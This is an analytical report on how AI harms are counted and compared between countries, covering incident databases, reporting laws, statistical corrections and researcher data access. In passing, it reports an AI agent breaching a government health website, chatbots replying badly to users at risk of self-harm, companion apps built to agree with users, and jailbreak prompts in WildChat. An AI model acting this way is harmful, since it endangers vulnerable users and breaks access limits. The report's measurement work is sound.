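The two sources differed most clearly in October 2023, when the operator Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state data fell almost to zero, but the average level in the media data rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to the extra coverage. It was not statistically significant, but an analyst with only the media data could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

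#### What the test means for chatbots

The correlation of 0.123 is weaker evidence against the AI Incident Database's series than it appears, because the series covers more than collisions in California. It includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software and a case in which the navigation app Waze was implicated during a wildfire, neither of which would appear in the state's collision reports.

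Small numbers also weaken the correlation. The database averaged about 0.6 incidents a month over its full series. Even if it had picked up collisions at random, with no media bias, the expected correlation would have been only about 0.37, assuming the state's monthly count had a standard deviation of half its average.

Abraham and colleagues argue that expert reading of incident reports reveals more than a formula does. They identified three turning points this way: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This shows that the reports contain useful information, but the researchers made the assessment themselves and did not test it with an independent panel.

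Nobody can repeat the test for chatbots without a comparable official count. Media data may be even less complete for chatbots than for collisions, because most conversations are private, while collisions happen on public streets. But chance variation would matter less in a database with hundreds of chatbot cases. The test also tracked one technology over time and did not compare countries. It gives analysts good reason to distrust rises and falls in media-based counts, but it does not provide an error rate for chatbots.

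Abraham and colleagues also applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents, for which they had no official count to check against. They found a lasting rise from March 2022 that persisted when they changed the settings, but this result could still be wrong if the underlying reports are biased. They adjusted for media attention using worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", so the method would not correct for a burst of coverage in a single country.

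### Which harms companies must report

Mandatory reports could avoid some of the biases of news coverage, but current laws apply to few of the harms that ordinary users experience. The table shows the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
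| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most serious disruption of infrastructure or a widespread breach | Authority in the country where the incident happened |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or a dangerous loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California Office of Emergency Services |
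| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Under the original Act, Article 73 was to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, Article 73 would produce few reports before 2028.

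Illinois has passed a similar law for large frontier developers, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

The public will see little of this information. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two EU articles go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California keeps individual reports confidential but must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. These summaries could show how many critical incidents companies reported, but they would help little in comparing harm between countries.

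If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the duty to report the death would depend on where it happened. In France, the provider of the underlying model might have to report it under Article 55 if it had evidence that the chatbot contributed. In California, the death would normally fall outside SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks and a few other dangerous failures. India had no general AI law in September 2025, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), so no AI-specific duty would apply there. If the provider reported the death in France, official records would show one case there and none in California or India.

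California's SB 243 addresses this kind of harm more directly. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret, because a company that refers users at the first sign of distress will report more referrals than one that ignores distress, even though the first company's product may be safer.

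Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, though more may follow. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor, Australia's prime minister announced plans in November 2026 for an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reporting. The plans followed a breach of a government health website by an OpenAI agent.

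Broader laws, such as breach notification rules, can also make AI incidents public. In November 2026, the monitor listed a case in South Korea in which a public employee had uploaded photographs of 189 people to ChatGPT. The authorities notified the people affected and reported the breach. In a country without such rules, the same mistake might never become public.

Lawmakers could broaden reporting without requiring formal notice of every minor harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, including for near misses. If every country used the same mandatory threshold, serious cases would be easier to compare. Voluntary reports could reveal new types of harm, but their number would still depend on how willing people were to report.

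### When reports surge but harm may not

A new duty to report incidents raises the official count even if nothing becomes more dangerous. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so its count of critical safety incidents starts at zero and can only rise. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious incidents every year and a new law raises the reporting rate from 5% to 60%. Its count would rise from 50 to 600, while the count in a neighbouring country with the same number of incidents but no such law would stay at 50.

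One person's search can have a similar effect. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026. During that period he searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases the database had missed. He added four Croatian deepfake scams, one from 2023 and three from 2024, along with similar scams from Albania, Kosovo and Bulgaria. A chart of cases by the date they entered the database would show a surge in Balkan fraud in early 2026.

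Sorting the cases by the date they occurred would put the scams in the right year, but it would not fix the comparison with countries whose news nobody had searched as carefully. The search still improved the database, and the cases it added show how much the earlier lack of Balkan entries could have misled an analyst.

News coverage can also encourage people to report harms. After New Zealand switched in 2007 to a new version of the thyroid drug Eltroxin with the same active ingredient, reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) found that reporting rates were highest in the regions with the most intense media coverage.

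The same effect probably contributes to the growth in AI incident reports. They rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME, which attributes part of the increase to greater media attention.

The clearest AI example comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it. NCMEC received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking data gathered to train its AI models.

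Most of the surge therefore came from one company's search of its training data, and it is not evidence that users generated 15 times as much abuse material. AI-generated abuse images may well have increased too, but the total is not enough to tell by how much. To find out, analysts would need separate counts for each company and for training data, uploads and AI-generated images.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies the same bias in NCMEC reports and Anthropic's count of banned accounts, which both reflect how much companies invest in detection.

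### Complaints from users and referrals to police

Users can report some harms themselves, but their options depend on where they live. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that host content to let people report illegal material, and most of these services must publish how many notices they receive. A user in a country without such a law may have only a feedback button, and the company can keep the number of complaints private.

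Even in the EU, the number of notices can differ from the number of harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that several users may report the same incident, and that outsiders cannot match a company's actions to individual notices. If 100 people report one deepfake in Germany and one person reports another in Portugal, Germany has 100 times as many notices but the same number of deepfakes.

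Language can widen the gap in reporting between countries. A complaint form in English will draw fewer reports from people who don't read English, and moderators who don't speak the user's language may dismiss valid complaints. A developer could measure this by comparing how often its classifiers flag a harm in each language with how often users complain about it. If Bengali and English conversations had similar rates of confirmed harm but Bengali speakers complained a tenth as often, the complaint channel would be the likely cause.

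Police records depend on what developers choose to report as well as on what users do. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer users to police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. Police data based on those referrals would include some threats of violence and almost no cases of suicide risk, however common each was.

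A single case can show how much discretion companies have over what they report to police. Atherton lists an allegation that OpenAI did not alert Canadian police after ChatGPT flagged a user's violent conversations before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. If a company lowers its threshold for referrals after such a case, police will receive more reports even if the number of threats users make stays the same.

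Companies may also have good reasons to treat countries differently. They may know which police unit to contact in Canada but not in a country where they have no staff. In some countries, telling the police about a user's political views or sexuality could put that user in danger. A company may refer few users in such countries to the police because it is cautious, so the number of referrals is a poor measure of how many users there threaten violence.

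## How far can statistics correct for regional gaps?

Analysts can correct for some gaps in usage data and incident reports. Every correction relies on outside data or an assumption about what went unrecorded, and a wrong assumption can make comparisons between countries less accurate.

### Sampling each country separately

A simple random sample of a chatbot's users contains many people from a few large countries and hardly anyone from small ones. In a stratified sample, the analyst draws from each country separately. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* did this with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, drawing up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user from April to September 2024. The sample had 54,841 users from 227 countries and territories, an average of 242 per place, so most places must have reached or come close to the 250-user limit.

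With 250 users, an analyst can estimate a share of 20% to within about five percentage points in any country, large or small. To get a global figure, the analyst has to weight the countries by size:

**global rate = sum, over all countries, of (country's share of all users × country's rate)**

If a harm affects 0.1% of users in a country with 90 million users and 0.5% in a country with 10 million, the combined rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%. A simple average of the two countries' rates would give 0.3%. The Copilot researchers warn that their sample does not represent overall use.

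The method depends on assigning each user to the right country. The researchers chose the country where most of the user's sessions took place, which corrects for a holiday abroad but not for someone who always connects through a VPN. They also left out users with fewer than five conversations and countries with fewer than 50 users.

A sample of 250 users per country is far too small to measure rare harms. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning, about two thirds of countries would have no cases in their samples. Estimating that 0.15% rate to within half its value would take around 10,000 users per country.

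### Reweighting the people in the data

Stratifying by country does not help if the recorded users in a country differ from its other AI users. Post-stratification corrects for known differences by dividing people into groups, such as age bands, and giving each group its true share of the population:

**corrected rate = sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the population × rate among its recorded users)**

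Suppose people under 30 make up 80% of a company's users in a country but 40% of the country's AI users, and a harm affects 0.2% of the company's younger users and 0.05% of its older ones. The uncorrected rate is 0.17%. Weighting each age group by its share of the country's AI users gives a corrected rate of 0.4 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 0.05% = 0.11%.

The analyst needs to know the ages of both the recorded users and AI users in general. A census gives the ages of all residents without identifying who uses AI, so finding the ages of AI users usually takes a survey. Errors in these outside figures carry over into the result. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), which adjusts Uruguay's 2023 census for people the census missed, warns of this problem with its own population totals. Estimates of AI use are much less reliable than a census.

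The correction also assumes that within each group, recorded and unrecorded users face the same risk. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) calls this exchangeability. The assumption apparently failed in the US vaccine surveys, whose estimates still had large errors after weighting.

Dividing people by age, sex, education and country soon produces thousands of groups, many with few or no recorded users. Multilevel regression with post-stratification fits a model that predicts each group's rate, then applies the same weights to the predictions. When a group has little data, the model relies more on data from similar groups. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) describes this partial pooling as an advantage over simple weighting, which has difficulty with empty groups. But partial pooling, like Microsoft's blending of country figures with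 the global average, can make an unusual country with little data look ordinary.

Calculating the weights requires the size of every combined group, such as people who are under 30 and live alone, but governments often publish only separate totals for each trait. Suppose half of a country's AI users are under 30 and half live alone, and a harm affects 0.6% of users who are both and 0.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.1% if no users under 30 live alone and 0.35% if all of them do. Analysts often assume that such traits are unrelated, which would give 0.225%.

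*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) proposes reporting the full range from the lowest to the highest possible estimate. In data on Swiss referendums, these ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas with high support for a proposal from those with low support. The ranges cover only uncertainty about group sizes, so they would not show whether a company's users differ from other people in the same group.

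### Why reweighting fails for an absent group

Another way to reweight is to count each recorded person as 1 / (their chance of being recorded) people. Someone with a 10% chance represents ten people, and someone with a 1% chance represents a hundred. The method can't account for people with no chance of being recorded, because none of them are in the data. *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) therefore assumes that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part, an assumption statisticians call positivity.

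Suppose 40% of a country's AI users use a chatbot whose developer monitors harm, and the other 60% use only a local companion app. The harm affects 0.1% of the first group and 0.3% of the second:

**overall rate = recorded share × recorded rate + missing share × missing rate = 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.22%**

The analyst can reweight the chatbot users by age, sex and region, but the result will still describe only chatbot users. If their risk is 0.1% in every group, every set of weights gives 0.1%. The error is the share of people missing from the data times the difference between their risk and the users' risk. If 60% of people are missing and their risk is 0.3%, the estimate is too low by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 percentage points. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) likewise notes that the severity of the problem depends on how many people are missing and how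 much they differ.

A regression model can hide this failure because it still predicts a rate for the missing group. The prediction assumes that companion app users face the same risk as chatbot users of the same age and sex, but the analyst may be trying to find out whether the product affects risk.

Some people are rarely recorded in usage data, such as those in China who get around the block on ChatGPT. Giving them large weights would not correct for this gap, because they differ too much from ordinary Chinese AI users to represent them.

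### Multipliers from a well-measured site

Epidemiologists often study under-detection closely in a few places and apply what they learn elsewhere. Reed, Chaves and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Influenza Disease Burden from Population-Based Surveillance Data in the United States*, used hospital records from a network that covers about 9% of the US population. At some of its sites, they checked how often doctors tested patients with respiratory infections for influenza and how accurate the tests were. They calculated:

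**multiplier = 1 / (share of patients tested × sensitivity of the test)**

If doctors test 40% of patients and the test detects half of the infections, the multiplier is 1 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 5, so each recorded case represents five infections.

For patients aged 65 and over in 2010–11, the combined multiplier for estimating real cases from recorded ones was 5.2, but it ranged from 2.2 to 11.6 across sites. A hundred recorded cases could therefore mean 220 real cases at one site and 1,160 at another. Some hospitals tested far more patients than others, and some used more accurate tests.

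To correct for missed cases, a developer could calculate a multiplier by carefully reviewing a large random sample of conversations in one country. If the developer estimated 1,000 cases in Brazil from this review and routine monitoring had found 200, the multiplier would be five. Applying it to 100 recorded cases in Peru would give an estimate of 500. Brazil would still have twice as many cases as Peru, because multiplying both counts by five leaves their ratio unchanged. If Peru's true multiplier were 12, it would have 1,200 cases, more than Brazil.

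Applying the same multiplier to every country can improve an estimate of the total, but it cannot correct a comparison between countries. To correct the comparison, the developer would need a separate review in each country, or at least in each language if language is the main reason for missed cases.

### Capture-recapture from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two lists by looking at how many appear on both. Ecologists developed it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. Suppose a developer's classifier flagged harmful conversations from 300 users in one country. A separate list has 100 users who complained, and 30 users are on both lists.

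| | Complained | Did not complain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 30 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 70 | Unknown |

The classifier caught 30 of the 100 users who complained. If it also caught 30% of everyone else who was harmed, the total is:

**total cases = first list × second list / cases on both = 300 × 100 / 30 = 1,000**

The lists contain 370 different people, so 630 cases are missing from both. Many health studies use Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small samples and gives a total of about 980 cases here. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* applies it to laboratory results and official disease notifications.

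The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure departures from this assumption with an odds ratio. In the example, an odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of complaining are three times as high for flagged users as for unflagged ones. The number missing from both lists is then:

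**missing cases = odds ratio × only on first list × only on second list / on both**

| Odds ratio | Missing from both lists | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 685 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 630 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 2,260 |

All three rows fit the two lists equally well. If severe cases are more likely both to trigger the classifier and to prompt a complaint, the true total is higher than the standard formula gives. It is lower if the developer suspends flagged accounts before their users can complain.

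*Legionnaires' disease* describes dependence between two lists of cases in Belgium, where the microbiologists who supplied one list were also legally required to report cases to the other. The overlap this created would make official reporting look more complete than it was. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the news sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also overlap substantially, so applying capture-recapture to the two databases would probably underestimate the number of incidents.

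A third list lets analysts check for some kinds of dependence between lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, but found only one study that had used that many. Even with three lists, analysts have to make an assumption about the people who are on none of them. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that models can fit the recorded data identically and still give completely different totals.

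Correcting each group's rate separately can change how the groups compare. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, between military personnel who were deployed in the 1991 Gulf War and those who were not. The recorded rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for deployed personnel and 0.38 for the others. Correction raised them to 0.76 and 0.44, increasing the ratio from 1.5 to 1.7. But estimates from six models ranged from 40 to 53 cases among deployed personnel, and the corrected rate appears to use the highest.

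For AI harms, the analyst would also need to match individuals across lists, which is impossible with aggregate statistics. The estimates would be very unstable in small countries. With lists of 30 and 10 people, the estimated total is 100 if three people match and 150 if only two do.

### Bounds when nothing is known about the missing part

If analysts know nothing about unrecorded users, they can still work out the lowest and highest possible rates by assuming that none or all of these users came to harm:

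**lowest rate = recorded share × recorded rate**

**highest rate = recorded share × recorded rate + missing share × 100%**

Suppose a developer's records cover 25% of a country's AI users, and 0.15% of those users show signs of suicidal planning. The rate for all AI users is then between 0.04% and 75%, a range too wide to be useful in practice.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addressed the same difficulty early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. It narrowed the range of possible infection rates by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was reasonable because patients usually needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test. Even so, the share of Illinois residents infected by 6 April 2020 could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 51.7%.

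Chatbot companies have no similar reason to assume that people outside their data are safer. An analyst could instead assume that unrecorded users are at most three times as likely as recorded users to show signs of suicidal planning. The upper limit in the example would then fall from 75% to 0.25 × 0.15% + 0.75 × 0.45% = 0.375%. The factor of three is a judgement, but anyone who disagrees can substitute another.

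Bounds can sometimes show which of two countries has the higher rate of harm without an exact estimate for either. Suppose a developer's data cover 80% of AI users in country A, where the recorded rate is 0.3%, and 50% in country B, where it is 0.1%. Country A's overall rate must be at least 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.24%, even if none of its unrecorded users came to harm. Country B could match that only if its unrecorded users had a rate of at least 0.38%, nearly four times that of its recorded users. If a survey showed that their rate was lower than this, the analyst could conclude that country A has the higher overall rate.

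### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues combine several of these assumptions in their study of how often chatbots respond badly to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They call their template for such questions SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe.

They estimated exposure and harm in four steps:

1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
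2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale up to all products. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

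Harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while harm per relevant conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33. Mengesha and colleagues classify such trends as follows:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The self-harm case counts as mitigating. To account for uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

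The 31.6% left unclassified is mostly a deliberate penalty for uncertainty. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in 14%, and barely changes in 4%. The method subtracts 14 from 82, treats the resulting 68% as the share it can classify, and divides that share between mitigating and escalating.

The percentages also depend on drawing harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If an error in exposure carried over into harm, and the overall uncertainty in harm stayed the same, the weight on mitigating would rise to about 80%. The random draws do not test the assumptions behind the estimates, so neither figure is the probability that chatbots became safer.

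#### Testing the assumptions

The 0.15% is a global figure for ChatGPT. If the true US figure were 0.3% in both years, exposure and harm would both double, and harm per exposure would stay the same. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, averaged over the months. Those tests used challenging conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary use may have been lower.

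Holding the 0.15% figure constant over time matters more for the number of harmful conversations. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, and the study applied it back to January 2024. If the true figure had been 0.3% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, harmful conversations would have fallen from 4.8 million to 4 million instead of rising. If it had been above 0.45% in 2024, exposure would also have fallen, and the classification would have changed to "receding".

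The study also applied OpenAI's figures to other companies' products, while ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%. Suppose other products had a third of US users in 2025 and still gave bad replies in 60% of relevant conversations. The overall rate would then be about 42%, still an improvement on 60%. The improvement would disappear if their users were also three times as likely to have such conversations and 78% of those conversations went badly. These assumptions may be too pessimistic for general chatbots, but Mengesha and colleagues note that companion apps attract teenagers and are designed to agree with users.

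There is therefore fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved on OpenAI's tests, and weaker evidence that US chatbots as a whole became safer. This evidence cannot support a comparison between countries. An analyst who repeated the calculation for India would change the number of users but use the same test results, so India would also go from 0.60 to about 0.33. The result would be nearly the same even if ChatGPT responded much worse in Hindi than in English.

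### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. The argument holds if the share of cases recorded stays the same:

**recorded growth = true growth × (share recorded in year 2 / share recorded in year 1)**

The table shows one case in which it does and one in which it does not.

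| What happens | True cases | Share recorded | Recorded cases | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording stays the same | 1,000 → 1,500 | 10% → 10% | 100 → 150 | +50% |
| A company leaves the country and users switch to downloadable models | 1,000 → 1,500 | 10% → 5% | 100 → 75 | −25% |

In the last row, harm rises by half while the recorded count falls by a quarter. A new reporting law can raise the count even if harm stays the same. A change in access can mislead even when the company records every case among its own users, because a free trial can add users and lower the rate without making anyone safer.

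False alarms distort measured growth even if their number is constant. If a detector raises 100 false alarms a year and true detections double from 50 to 100, the total rises from 150 to 200, which looks like 33% growth instead of 100%. The analyst has to remove the false alarms before calculating growth, for example with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Reporting can change a great deal within a few years. *Estimating dengue under-reporting in Puerto Rico using a multiplier model* (Shankar, Rodríguez-Acosta and colleagues, 2018) estimated how many cases of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, each recorded case represented. For hospital patients, the multiplier fell from nine in 2006 to five in 2010. For outpatients, it was 115 in 2008 and 21 in 2010. The differences came from changes in which laboratory tests were used and how many results were inconclusive.

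The fall from nine to five is a factor of 1.8, about the same as the fall in harm per exposure in the self-harm study. A similar change in how completely AI harms were recorded could therefore create or hide a trend of that size. AI products and reporting rules have changed quickly since 2024, so analysts should not assume without evidence that the share of harms recorded has stayed the same. Repeating a small, careful review each year with the same case definition would show whether it had.

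When each country records a stable share of cases, analysts can compare growth between countries even if they cannot compare levels. If one country consistently records 40% of cases and another 5%, a recorded rise of 50% in the first and 100% in the second both match the true rises. Harm is growing faster in the second country, though its rate of harm may be higher or lower than the first country's.

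### When to abstain

Analysts should draw no conclusion when reasonable assumptions lead to opposite results and no evidence favors one assumption over another. For capture-recapture, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues likewise advise researchers to produce no estimate if they cannot justify an assumption about the unrecorded cases.

Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a valid finding, and abstain when experts cannot agree on a plausible range or when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. In a study of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, they found only a handful of documented US cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. They could not tell from the public data where between these figures the number of wrongful arrests lay, so they did not classify the trend.

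The researchers also have a rule to abstain from using incident databases to infer a trend if either period has fewer than three matching incidents. In the self-harm study, the AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Under the rule, the database alone could not support a trend, although the researchers cite the increase as consistent with their main estimate.

A developer that cannot compare two countries can still publish its case counts and the estimated range of coverage for each. Suppose it records 40 cases of a harm in Kenya and believes that its records cover between 5% and 50% of AI use there. If unrecorded users face the same risk, Kenya has between 80 and 800 cases, so the developer cannot tell whether Kenya has more than the 300 it estimates for Ghana. If a survey then showed that coverage was between 20% and 30%, Kenya's total would be between 133 and 200,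 which is below the estimate for Ghana.

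## What have independent researchers been allowed to see so far?

AI developers hold most of the data needed to correct regional figures. Outside researchers have mainly had to work with conversations that users agreed to share or had already published. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams use its usage data to study their own questions, though none of the teams set out to measure harm.

### The case for access

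When Nicholas argued for access in August 2024, companies let outsiders test their models for weaknesses (red teaming) but did not show them how people used the products. Red teaming can show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice under pressure, but not how many people receive such advice.

He expected usage data to help policymakers direct limited resources to the most common harms and judge whether a safeguard does more good than harm. In 2024, for example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without knowing how many people had relied on Gemini for this, outsiders could not tell whether the change blocked more misinformation than useful answers. Usage data could also reveal harms that nobody had predicted. Journalists and health officials could see children eating laundry detergent capsules in TikTok videos, but they would not see a chatbot recommending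 something similar in a private conversation.

Nicholas proposed that users donate their chat histories, that companies publish reports on how people use their products, and that companies give researchers direct access, possibly by running queries for them. But donors may not be typical users, direct access threatens privacy, and company reports can turn into marketing, as he largely concluded the report Microsoft published in 2024 had. He also wanted neutral third parties to help choose the researchers, and companies to have no veto over what the researchers publish.

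### What outsiders used instead

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the best-known public collection, comes from a chatbot that gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. Other collections, of which *sharetrawl* is the most current, gather chats that people published through share links. In donation studies, such as the one by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, people give researchers their own chat histories.

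| Source | Who is in it | Countries | Latest data | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot that required no account | US 21.6%, Russia 15.6%, China 10.0% (first million conversations) | July 2025 | Removed from the open version, mostly kept in a restricted one |
| sharetrawl | People who published chats from nine AI services | Not recorded | September 2026 | Kept, except child-safety material |
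| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 paid online workers | India 557, Brazil 246, Nigeria 243, Pakistan 206 | February 2026 for India, December 2025 elsewhere | Complete histories, without names and contact details |

A quarter of WildChat's first million conversations came from Russia and China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. India, which has the second-largest share of Claude use, is not among the nine countries with the most WildChat conversations. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 62% involved creative writing or help with writing, and 7% involved programming.

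A few users can also account for most of the harmful conversations in the data. The most common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A count by conversation would therefore be about 18 times as high as a count by user.

Anyone studying harm also has to check which version of WildChat they have. The open version, *WildChat-4.8M*, leaves out 1,543,476 toxic conversations, about a third of the full collection. Researchers can request *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, which keeps them but omits everything flagged as sexual content involving minors. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from the open version. Its results describe ordinary use in one country, but the same data can't be used to estimate how much misuse occurs there.

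Still, WildChat lets researchers read the text and test their detectors on it. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over users' messages. One flagged 8.1% of the messages and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. They read messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each detector was missing many real cases.

Published chats are more recent but even less representative. Sharetrawl's maintainers warn that people share what is interesting, impressive, funny or outrageous. Their labelling models flagged 6.2% of conversations as harmful. Of those, 84% involved misinformation and 13% sexual content. In WildChat, 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. The labelling systems differ, and OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, but people are probably also less willing to publish sexual conversations.

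The same selection makes it hard to compare products. The models flagged 10.4% of the Grok conversations in sharetrawl and 4.1% of the ChatGPT conversations, but these rates depend on which conversations each product's users chose to post on sites where the maintainers could find them, such as Reddit, GitHub and WeChat. Researchers can't use the data to compare countries because it includes only the language of each chat, and a chat in Portuguese could come from Brazil, Portugal or Angola. Of the three large collections compared in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, only WildChat records where users are.

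Donated data includes a person's history along with answers to survey questions, which the other sources lack. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 donors' first three active months with their last three. The share of conversations in which these people mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points, so new types of users joining ChatGPT cannot explain all of the growth.

Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*, by researchers at New York University, warns that it is impossible to measure directly how people willing to donate their data differ from everyone else. A survey can reveal part of the difference. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on an earlier survey of 303 adults who used the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate conversations and 130 supplied usable transcripts. All 303 had answered questions about their attachment to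 the chatbot, so researchers could compare donors with people who declined, but not with users who never took the survey.

People can now donate their chat histories from more products. In 2024, Nicholas found that ChatGPT let users download their chats but Gemini, Claude, Bing's chatbot and Grok did not. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used Gemini histories from a company that pays people to share data. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people uploaded ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that labelled them and sent the researchers only the labels. This protects donors, but the researchers cannot check the labels against the text.

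All these samples are small for studying rare harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, a group of 1,252 donors would include about two such users.

### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, although Nicholas had suggested leaving the choice to a neutral party.

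Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions, and Anthropic Insights answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from the programming tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's appendix, all the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max accounts, and none came from business or API customers. The Claude Code users had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

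The teams never saw a Claude conversation. They tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, and could revise them once more before Anthropic ran them on Claude data. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up.

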